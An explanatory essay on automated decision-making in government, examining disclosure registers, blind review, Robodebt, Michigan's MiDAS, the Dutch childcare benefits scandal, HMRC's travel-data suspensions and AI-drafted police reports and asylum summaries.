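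The audits also can't show whether a tool assessed a particular candidate correctly, because they compare how often it selects men and women, or people of different ethnic groups. If an applicant lost an interview because the software misread her dates of employment and scored her as having no experience, an audit could still find no bias. The notice to candidates is the part of the law that would be useful to her.

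Public registers list the automated systems themselves, so they can disclose automation even when the people affected are not told about it. The Netherlands set up a register of government algorithms after its childcare benefits scandal. In October 2024 the national audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and found only 5% of them, about 22, in the register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

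Many of the systems missing from the register were harmless to individuals. The count included 167 experiments, and the examples ranged from meeting note-taking software to a robot dog that inspects prison cells. But the audit office classed 82 of the counted systems as having regulatory or compliance roles. Even if every registered system had been one of those 82, about 60 of them would have been missing from the register.

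Registration was voluntary at the time, and the Dutch data protection authority was pressing to make it mandatory. The audit office had noticed that agencies tended not to class their systems as risky, which would spare them the stricter EU rules. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems.

Britain publishes transparency records for individual tools, including the Universal Credit advances model, but a claimant would have to know of that model's record, find it and guess that it applied to her own request. Privacy International learned from disclosed documents how immigration officials handle IPIC's recommendations. In August 2025 it complained to the ICO about IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring, arguing that migrants cannot challenge these tools because the Home Office does not adequately inform them (Privacy International, 2025).

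Registers and transparency records have little direct effect on *c*, since few people search a government website after a refusal. Both probably work through intermediaries such as welfare advisers. An adviser who has read the record of the advances model could recognise the pattern in several clients' refusals, which a single reviewer with two files could not do.

### Blind review with a record

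In DWP's checks on benefit advances, staff can't tell the model's referrals from the control group. This is the clearest example of blind review in use. Someone at the department still has to know which requests the model referred to compare the two groups.

Suppose a department sends its staff 1,000 requests, made up of 800 that a model flagged and 200 chosen at random from those it let through. Staff can't tell from the screen which requests were flagged. They decline 200 of the flagged requests (25%) and 20 of the others (10%). The department now knows that the flag has some value, because staff declined flagged requests two and a half times as often without seeing it.

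It also learns about requests that nobody would otherwise have opened. If the model lets through 50,000 requests, a 10% rate in the sample suggests that about 5,000 of them would have failed a check. With a sample of only 200, the true number could plausibly be from about 2,900 to 7,100. Override rates don't include these cases, because staff can't override a decision that never reaches them.

If staff had seen the words "high risk" on the 800 requests, they might have declined 30% of them instead of 25%. Nobody could then say whether the extra 40 were fraudulent requests that the label helped staff catch or honest ones that it made look suspicious. Blind review avoids this problem because staff decide without seeing the label.

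The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) makes a similar case for random samples in fraud detection. The Dutch regulator recommends building a random sample into the process to counteract the two key risks it names, discrimination and over-reliance on the algorithm. A sample also helps an organisation measure how efficient its algorithm is and discover types of fraud that the algorithm wasn't set up to detect. The regulator says the right design depends on the context.

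A random sample can reveal discrimination by providing a comparison for each group. If staff decline 25% of the flagged requests from one age group and 8% of those from another, while the random samples from both groups fail equally often, the model is flagging the second group too often. DWP found differences of this kind between age groups in its own model. The sample does less about over-reliance unless the organisation also hides which files were chosen at random, because caseworkers who know can relax on those files and still have reason to defer to the algorithm on the rest.

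If four in five files come from the model, a caseworker who assumes they all do will be right 80% of the time, even when the source is hidden. A larger random share makes this guess less reliable but delays payments to more honest people. In the example, 180 of the 200 people in the random sample had done nothing to attract attention but still had to wait for their money. The department can defend that delay more easily if it uses the results to correct the model than if it only records them.

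Staff who can't see the model's rating can still make mistakes. Ruth's caseworker would have misread her payslips with or without the words "high risk", and the department would have recorded her refusal as confirming the model's rating. To correct its records, the department would have to replace each refusal overturned on appeal with the final result. Wrong refusals that were never appealed would still count as correct, making the model look more accurate than it is.

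The department can hide the model's flag from the caseworker until sign-off and still tell the claimant about it. The system records which requests the model flagged, so after the caseworker has decided, it could add a sentence to the letter saying that software selected the request for checking and that the caseworker didn't know this. Ruth would then have learned why someone opened her file. She could also have told the official who reviewed her objection, who would have known that the first caseworker's doubts, however mistaken, weren't influenced by the flag.

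## Robodebt and MiDAS: accusations that no human had checked

DWP can hide a model's flag from its caseworkers only because a caseworker reviews the case before a decision is made. Two government schemes of the 2010s made many decisions without that review. In Australia, software calculated that people on benefits owed money. In Michigan, software made fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment insurance. An Australian royal commission, several American courts and Michigan's own re-check of more than 60,000 cases have since documented what happened.

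### How averaging creates a debt

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as their earnings rose. From 2015, according to Information Age, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing these reports with pay data from the tax office. The press called the scheme Robodebt. The tax office's figures were annual, so the department divided them evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

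Suppose Tom packs fruit from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. From January to June he has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The software therefore counts A$13,000 as income from the 13 fortnights when he was claiming, although he earned nothing then.

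The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight for a person with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Someone earning A$1,000 would get A$425 less. The software calculates that the department overpaid Tom by that amount 13 times and bills him for A$5,525, although he owes nothing.

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, and hid it while claiming benefits for the same six months, would also have A$26,000 on record and receive the same demand, but that demand would be correct. The yearly figure alone is not enough to tell the two people apart. Averaging is reliable only when pay is steady, and people who move on and off benefits are less likely than most to have steady pay.

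Payslips would settle a mismatch like Tom's. Before the scheme, a compliance officer would normally look into it, and the department had the legal power to demand payroll records from his employer. Under Robodebt, Tom had to explain the mismatch himself, and if he didn't, the software used the average. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, published by iTnews, quotes the Royal Commission's description of rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips five or more years old.

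### What Australians could find out

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the department's early letters were unclear and left out important information, such as the phone number of the team handling the reviews. If Tom had read "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight you claimed", he would have seen the mistake at once. He would have learned much less from being told only that a computer had compared his records.

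Cabinet also lacked this information when it approved the scheme. The social services department warned in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging, the scheme's central fault, according to the Law Society Journal. Concerns about legality arose again inside the department in 2018. The matters that the Royal Commission referred to Australia's anti-corruption commission included these concerns and the department's dealings with the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, according to the anti-corruption commission's report, NACC (2026).

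Robodebt was attracting heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator, APRA. For nearly three years, then, anyone who followed the news could know that software was producing the debts and roughly how.

People who appealed often reached a human who understood the problem. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard social security cases, and numerous decisions at its first level rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal member could cancel the debt under appeal but could not order the department to stop averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so the department could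 keep sending letters despite repeated losses. An appeal would have brought the question to a higher level, where rulings were public.

In the terms of the earlier formula, *r* was high for people who reached a sympathetic tribunal member, but *c* was low, and each correction helped only one person. The scheme ended after the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato had no proper basis. By then, according to Mortgage Business, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The department had collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

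The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation came to A$112 million, or about A$280 each if shared equally among 400,000 people. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013, produced accusations of dishonesty as well as debts. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it did this.

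When an employer's records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen online contact and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The software had no means of working out intent, which is the difference between fraud and a mistake. It usually issued its findings at night.

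The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then began taking their tax refunds. The agency could also take part of their wages.

MiDAS also averaged income, but over three months instead of a year. Khadija Cole, one of the five, received a finding that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. The identical amounts suggest that software had divided a quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Cole later settled with the state and conceded that she owed money, so she may have been overpaid, but the weekly figures are not evidence of what she earned in any week.

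Old claims made it more likely that the agency's questionnaires would go unanswered. According to Government Technology, MiDAS went through cases dating back as far as 2007. Many people had since found work and stopped checking their online accounts, or had moved. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire to an address she testified she had already left, and several of its letters to her came back undelivered over nearly two years. It collected almost $6,000 from her, partly by taking her wages. Michelle Davison said she learned of the accusation when the tax authorities diverted her refund.

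### What the forms left out

These people had not received, or had not noticed, the accusation itself, which was a more basic problem than not knowing about the software. Those who opened the questionnaire read that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". It did not explain what the agency suspected or that failing to respond would count as fraud. The later notice told them that their actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", again without giving a reason for suspecting intent. Two of the three documents that arrived together had the same title and form number but different contents.

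Earlier forms had been more informative. Before MiDAS, the agency told another claimant, Hyon Pak, which employer had reported him and what that employer had reported, and he wrote back with an explanation. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to put "fraud" in the title of the new questionnaire, explain what the employer had shown, and state how much money was at stake, but the agency did none of this.

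CSG had also suggested that MiDAS only recommend a decision, leaving an examiner to make it and a manager to approve any departure from the recommendation. Claimants would then have had a human reviewer, though one with a reason to agree, like the officials who must explain only their rejections of the Home Office's recommendations. Instead, the agency let MiDAS issue most of the fraud findings with no examiner involved. CSG had urged managers to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. That reluctance had been a form of human override, which the agency lost through automation.

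The forms also named the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, under the words "authorized by", according to the court's 2021 ruling in the same case. She had approved the forms in general but had not looked at the individual cases. A claimant would have had good reason to believe that an official had approved the accusation.

Agency staff could tell when MiDAS had moved a case from one stage to the next, because the word "batch" appeared beside that stage on their screens. One of Mendyk's findings passed through its last stages within seconds, outside office hours. So the people best able to see that no human had decided were the agency's own employees. The agency's lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules without success.

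Outsiders detected the automation from the number of cases. Michigan Public (2015) interviewed Steve Gray, who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers and had noticed a jump in fraud cases when the new system started. He called it "robo-fraud". One man in the same report, Patterson, spent $2,000 he had set aside for taxes on a lawyer, and an administrative judge found no evidence of fraud. The hearing resolved Patterson's own case, but it could not have shown anyone the pattern Gray saw.

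The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a few weeks after that report. Moffett-Massey testified that staff had alerted her to fraud findings on matters that normally have nothing to do with fraud, such as late filing.

### The re-check, with and without an investigator

Michigan then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, which agencies rarely do. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for findings the software made alone and those it passed to an investigator.

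| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings re-checked | Share reversed | Reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Reports about MiDAS usually give an error rate of 93%, which comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases that the state reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017). The lawyers in *Cahoo* later conceded that the state had never produced the report behind the 93% figure and that they had relied on news articles. The 85% figure is better because it covers all the findings made by software alone that people had not appealed. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but in early 2017 the state gave roughly that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose findings it later confirmed.

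In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought that the claimant had received too much money, but not through fraud, so the penalty was wrong even where the debt was correct.

The table includes only accusations that ended in a penalty, and the agency did not publish how many accusations its investigators dropped, so we can't tell whether the investigators halved the errors. If their cases started out as bad as the others, with 85 wrong accusations for every 15 right ones, the investigators must have dropped about 86% of the wrong ones to end up with 44% wrong, which would be remarkably good. Perhaps instead they dropped none, and the agency sent them the stronger cases, such as those where an employer had supplied details. The 44% is therefore consistent with a catch rate at sign-off (*s*) anywhere between zero and 86%.

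The way staff worked suggests that the true rate was well below the top of that range. The court found that employees who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as MiDAS, and these required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. A person who follows such a rule can't catch the errors it produces. In Davison's file, for example, employees' names appear beside nearly every stage, but the agency accused her without checking that the questionnaire had reached her. She won a late appeal in 2017.

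*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers the cases with some staff involvement. It gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals, which made up 47.5% of the cases the agency had re-checked by then.

| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
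| It contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The same kind of arithmetic as Robodebt's caused 72% of these errors, even though a member of staff had been involved. A phone call or letter that reached the claimant might have prevented another 15%, and possibly some of the 72%, since claimants could have said which weeks they had worked.

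The re-check also gives a rough estimate of how much review on request can achieve. Claimants had appealed 4,955 fraud findings from the period, and the agency later found some 44,100 errors in cases that nobody had appealed. Even if every appealed finding was wrong and was corrected, appeals would have fixed only about 10% of the errors. The re-check didn't depend on anyone knowing about the software, or even about the accusation. But it came two years after the agency turned the automatic findings off, and by then the state owed people $20.8 million in refunds.

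### What the courts decided

The first federal lawsuit ended in a settlement, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (February 2017). The agency agreed to send fraud notices by post as well as by email, obtain wage records that showed which week people had worked, and delay collection during appeals. It said it had already adopted many of these changes. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely from a mismatch that a computer has identified.

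In the long-running case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim to proceed on the claimants' account of the facts. Officials had argued that the software, not they, had made the false findings. The judges replied that "MiDAS did not create itself". The officials were trying to blame a machine they had set up, unlike Elish's operators, who took the blame for machines they barely controlled.

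In 2021 the district court found the questionnaires plainly inadequate and pointed out that fixing them would have cost very little, since the state only had to add a basic reason for its suspicion to a standard form. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining officials. The evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that this was unconstitutional, so the officials had immunity. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough, which is the question that matters most here.

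The claimants are awkward examples of people who were not informed. Someone had opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. The emails telling her to check the account did not indicate that anything important was there, and she was no longer claiming benefits. This complicates her legal case, but it also shows that a claimant can open the page containing an agency's notice without learning that she has been accused of fraud.

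Most of the money came from a separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which claimed that the agency had violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process and collected money unlawfully. According to the State of Michigan (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded anyone who had lost money earlier, whether or not they had understood why. In 2022 the court held that the claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. The Ford School's account notes that the people covered by the settlement waited nearly nine years.

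### Which failure did the damage

Both schemes used an unreliable method, left people to prove their innocence, involved little or no human judgement, and gave poor notice. One can separate these faults by asking what would have changed if the agency had fixed only one of them.

Without averaging, Tom would have no debt, so there would be nothing for a letter to explain or a tribunal to correct. On the Michigan figures, dropping averaging would have removed 72% of the wrong findings that involved staff. It would have helped less with the findings made by software alone, if most of them were real overpayments that MiDAS had labelled as fraud.

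Those errors came mainly from putting the burden of proof on the accused. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as an admission of fraud, and most people didn't respond. If the agency had needed some evidence of intent before adding a penalty, an unanswered questionnaire would have led at most to a demand for repayment. Robodebt had a milder form of the same rule, in which the department used the average unless the recipient could show that it was wrong.

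A human decision-maker would have helped only if they were free to ignore the rule and able to get better information. That was not true of the Michigan employees who followed the decision rules, and nearly half of the findings that involved staff were wrong. But a person who spent an hour reading each file and phoning the claimant could have helped a lot. At that rate, checking the 40,195 findings made by software alone would have taken one person about 22 years, or 12 people the 22 months that the system ran. Paying them would have cost much less than the $20.8 million in refunds.

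In Michigan, a posted letter stating the accusation, the employer's figures and the deadline would have given many more people a chance to object before the agency took their money. Mentioning software would probably have mattered less. In Australia, people received the demand but didn't know where the number came from, so an explanation of the averaging would have helped them most. Both cases are reasons to give fuller notice, but they give little support to a bare statement that a computer was involved.

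Pak's case shows the limits of even a good notice. The agency told him what it suspected, he answered, and a member of staff judged his case, so the court dismissed his claim. But the agency later allowed him a late appeal and reversed its fraud findings against him.

Public knowledge of the automation did not always lead to quick corrections. Michigan stopped making automatic findings in new cases within weeks of the first public complaints about "robo-fraud", although staff warnings probably counted for more than the publicity. In Australia, the scheme continued for nearly three years after the public learned of it. The difference was whether someone with authority over the whole system chose to stop it, and a letter to a claimant cannot make that happen. The faulty method and the burden of proof created most of the wrong accusations, and poor notice then made them much harder to remove.

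That judgement rests on two cases that people investigated because they had gone badly wrong. They leave out smaller failures and, like the American court judgments, can't be used to estimate how often hidden automation does harm. Gray noticed the pattern in Michigan because thousands of people were in trouble at the same time. If a system wrongly refused 30 people a year in one county, each might hire a lawyer or give up without anyone noticing a pattern. Telling those people about the software could matter more than it did in Michigan or Australia, because they would not learn about it from publicity. We also can't learn much from either scheme about sign-off by people who are free to disagree, since one scheme had removed them and the other had tied them to the rules.

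### Australia's new rules

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language that they automate decisions and how, and independent experts could examine business rules and algorithms. The report also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a policy of not collecting debts while people dispute them, unless the law expressly allows it.

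Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the failure at the tribunal. It recommended that the department have a system for identifying first-level decisions that raise significant legal questions and bringing them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. If these measures had been in place in 2017, the first few rulings against averaging could have reached people with the power to stop it. However, the Commission did not recommend that each decision letter disclose the use of automation, so Tom would have had to visit the website to find out.

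The government agreed to consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation that drew more than 40 submissions. In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney complained that nothing had changed. Her *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) argues that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little capacity to override the computer. The same argument in The New Daily (2026) adds that a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, a claimant with full notice and a sympathetic reviewer could still get the same answer if the error is in the rules rather than the data.

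Terry Carney, a law professor who rejected several Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, tests Australia's plans in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). He asks how citizens would discover that automation might be the flaw in a decision, how they could have the decision reviewed, and how one person's review would lead to action on the whole system. In the Robodebt years, people had a reasonable way to get a decision reviewed, but there was no way for one person's review to lead to action on the whole system.

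From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act require government agencies and most larger companies to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. It therefore covers software that only helps an official decide, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally does not.

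The policy must list the kinds of personal information that the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. It does not have to explain the method or tell anyone about their own case. Under this rule, Tom could have learned that the department uses tax data to look for overpayments, but not that it had divided his A$26,000 by 26. A welfare adviser or journalist might learn more by reading the policies of many agencies and asking each one how its program works.

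## Officials who signed off without knowing what the machine had done

Robodebt and MiDAS mostly issued accusations without an official looking at the case. In other schemes an official did look at it and could have decided differently, but knew little about what the software had done. The most damaging example was in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

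### A risk score without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered day care, from a third for families on high incomes to as much as 96% for those on low ones. The tax authorities pay it in advance and work out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 they began using a risk classification model, which scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate. After a high score, the authorities suspended the parent's payments and an official investigated the file by hand, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

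The official could not see what had produced the score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it scored higher. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk has to guess why, and may assume the first oddity in the paperwork is the reason. If the screen had shown that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, the official would have known that the flag might have nothing to do with the paperwork.

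The Dutch officials therefore had neither the protection of blind review nor enough information to judge what the suspicion was worth.

The tax authorities also had to show that their new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave them an incentive to seize money whether or not an accusation was right. An official could label a parent a fraudster for even a small mistake.

Officials asked the parents they were investigating for more evidence, but often did not answer when parents asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong. Parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not find out anything useful about the model. Unlike Ruth, who knew the dispute was about her earnings, these parents had to guess what they were accused of. Amnesty, citing the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, writes that for many years they had no chance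 of proving their innocence.

Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The affair became public in 2018. The committee reported in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the government fell the next month.

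### What the law did without the model

Much of the harm in the affair would have happened without the algorithm, though most accounts mention it early. Suppose Samira's day care costs €12,000 a year and the state pays 96%, or €11,520. She owes the remaining €480 but misreads a bill and pays €400. As the tax authorities applied the rules, they could reclaim the whole benefit if a parent's contribution was incomplete, so Samira's €80 mistake leaves her owing €11,520.

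When an official labelled a parent a fraudster, the authorities applied a fixed rule. They assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, and nobody checked whether this was true. The assumption barred parents from repaying in instalments. The authorities used the €3,000 threshold simply to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The rule was itself an automated decision, though a clerk could have applied it by hand.

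Review on request can't do much for people when the rule itself is the problem. Samira would still have been €80 short if the official handling her file had known exactly how the model worked, and a reviewer or judge who checked whether she had paid her full share would have found the same shortfall. Cases did reach judges while the authorities were applying these rules, since Amnesty illustrates the size of the debts with a 2017 ruling by the Council of State, one of the country's highest administrative courts.

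The model affected whose mistakes officials noticed. In a hypothetical case, 500 of 10,000 families with Dutch citizenship and 500 of 10,000 without it have made a slip like Samira's. The model sends officials 500 files from the first group and 2,000 from the second. Within each group its selection is no better than chance, so officials find 25 slips among the citizens and 100 among the others. Families without Dutch citizenship lose their benefits four times as often, although they make mistakes equally often and all 125 decisions follow the rules. Someone reviewing any one of those decisions would see a real slip and no sign of discrimination.

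The model also learned from experience, and Amnesty International says this created a loop in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more and more. The invented figures show how that could happen. If the authorities fed the 125 errors back into the model without adjusting for how many files they had opened in each group, it would have four times as many examples of mistakes by non-citizens as by citizens.

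The Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's approach, including its use of algorithms, unlawful and discriminatory, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Amnesty concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling, but calls the model a small, though important, part of the scandal. By June 2021 some 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims of the whole system, including the repayment rules and the labels that officials gave by hand, so the number is a poor guide to how many people the model selected.

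Notice would therefore have helped with only part of the problem. Parents who knew that citizenship counted against them could have complained of discrimination years earlier, and officials might have given the score less weight, but neither would have reduced Samira's debt.

### Child benefit stopped over flight records

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families based on travel records. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and claimants who move abroad usually lose it. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them with airline data and sent back the details of those who seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more.

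The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the trouble to a check that HMRC dropped. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which shows what employers pay their employees. Somebody still on a British payroll had probably not emigrated. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches, and 61% of the remaining claimants were ineligible.

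For the full scheme, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister said that HMRC left the check out "to streamline the process". With the check moved, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, when its only evidence was the travel data. By April 2026 the enquiries had ended as follows:

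| Outcome | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible, after the family replied | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a late PAYE check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

On these figures, HMRC had stopped the payments of about 14,150 families who were entitled to them, or 59%. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports a higher, earlier count of 17,048 payments resumed by the end of December 2025. Some of those families may later have been found ineligible, because HMRC settled most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

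Some people in each group may be misclassified. Once the problems were clear, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so a few people counted as eligible may not have been. The ineligible group includes people who never replied, whose benefit HMRC ended after a month. HMRC did not treat silence as fraud, as Michigan had, but some of the 9,010 may be eligible people who had moved house or given up on the form.

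HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff decided on each suspension using guidance. New enquiries rose from 268 in the second week of September to 5,240 in one week in late October. Some errors suggest that staff looked at little beyond the match. For example, HMRC opened enquiries into families whose supposed absence had ended before the child was born, which staff could have found by comparing two dates.

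The staff could not have known everything that the matching did, because HMRC didn't know either. In the pilot the Home Office had searched the previous 12 months of travel, but for the full scheme it searched five years, which nobody had planned. HMRC discovered the change only after the scheme had started, partly because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before.

HMRC did know about other weaknesses in the travel data. The Home Office had advised that the data could not settle where someone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The data covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry still seemed to be abroad. People in Northern Ireland often return through the Republic of Ireland, over a land border that leaves no record, and about 800 of them were among those suspended.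 HMRC had designed the pilot's checks around these limits. When it moved the main check, the temporary staff had to act on the matches without the step that had compensated for these faults.

Keeping the check would have helped, but less than the press coverage suggested. It eventually cleared 5,327 families, 38% of those wrongly suspended. The other 62% would still have lost their money for a time, in part because PAYE doesn't cover self-employed people. HMRC has since started giving claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments, which probably does more for that 62%.

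### What the letters said, and how fast people replied

The letters told families that their payments had stopped and gave them a month to prove that they lived in Britain. HMRC asked for tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. People who had cancelled a trip had no return ticket to send. Those who had travelled within Europe, probably the majority, got a 14-page, 73-question form that HMRC had not tested.

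The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that families still had to complete the form after HMRC admitted the problem. HMRC apologised to people whose payments it had suspended incorrectly and promised not to suspend any payments "until we have checked with the recipient first".

The letters were bad, but they told people what they were accused of, and people knew better than HMRC whether they had moved abroad. By February 2026 HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme. It noticed the problem in mid-October, as calls, press reports and complaints from MPs increased, and stopped opening enquiries at the end of that month. Robodebt, by contrast, continued for nearly three years after its fault became public. The HMRC families also lost money straight away, which gave them a strong reason to call, and HMRC suspended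 payments to thousands of them within a few weeks.

Like Robodebt, the case is a better argument for stating the source of the data than for adding the word "automated". As of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

### Police reports with no first draft

The Dutch officials and HMRC's staff knew that a computer had picked out the files in front of them. When software writes the text of a document, later readers may not know that a computer was involved.

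Axon, an American company that sells body cameras to police forces, also sells Draft One, a program that uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a written report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and fill in bracketed gaps. The officer then signs a statement that the report reflects what they remember and pastes the text into the force's system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window. The digital rights group EFF investigated the program in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals, and found no way to tell afterwards which sentences came from the officer.

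Axon deliberately designed its AI tool for police reports to delete evidence of AI use. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains responsible for it. It added that police have long kept only the final version of a report.

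The comparison with ordinary drafts is fair if the only question is what the officer vouches for. It doesn't hold for tracing an error, because an officer's own drafts have only one author. Axon's controls against unread reports have also failed. The company told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass them at least three times.

Some forces add a sentence to each report saying that Draft One produced it, which lets staff search for those reports. When EFF asked the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida for its AI-written reports, staff searched for the program's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, whose reports carry no such sentence, replied that they could not make a list. The program's logs record when an officer requested a draft, but someone would have to check them officer by officer. Axon tracks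 which reports use the program, and it exported the data for Frederick when a journalist asked for the reports.

Without a list of the reports written with AI, nobody can compare a sample of them with the recordings. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have a similar problem. They refuse police narratives written with AI, but they can enforce this only if the police tell them or the AI use is evident from the text.

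California has since passed SB 524, which EFF supported in 2025. It requires police to disclose when AI wrote all or part of an official report, and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. EFF argued that police could not lawfully use Draft One under such a rule unless Axon changed the tool's design. The duty to keep the draft may matter more than the disclosure, because a lawyer who has both versions can see what the officer changed.

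### Summaries of asylum interviews

In Britain the Home Office decides asylum claims based largely on an interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 its caseworkers have had one tool that summarises the transcript and another that searches and summarises policy on the claimant's country. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken. Caseworkers know that software wrote the summary, but the claimant does not, and anyone who later reads a refusal signed by the caseworker has no obvious way to tell.

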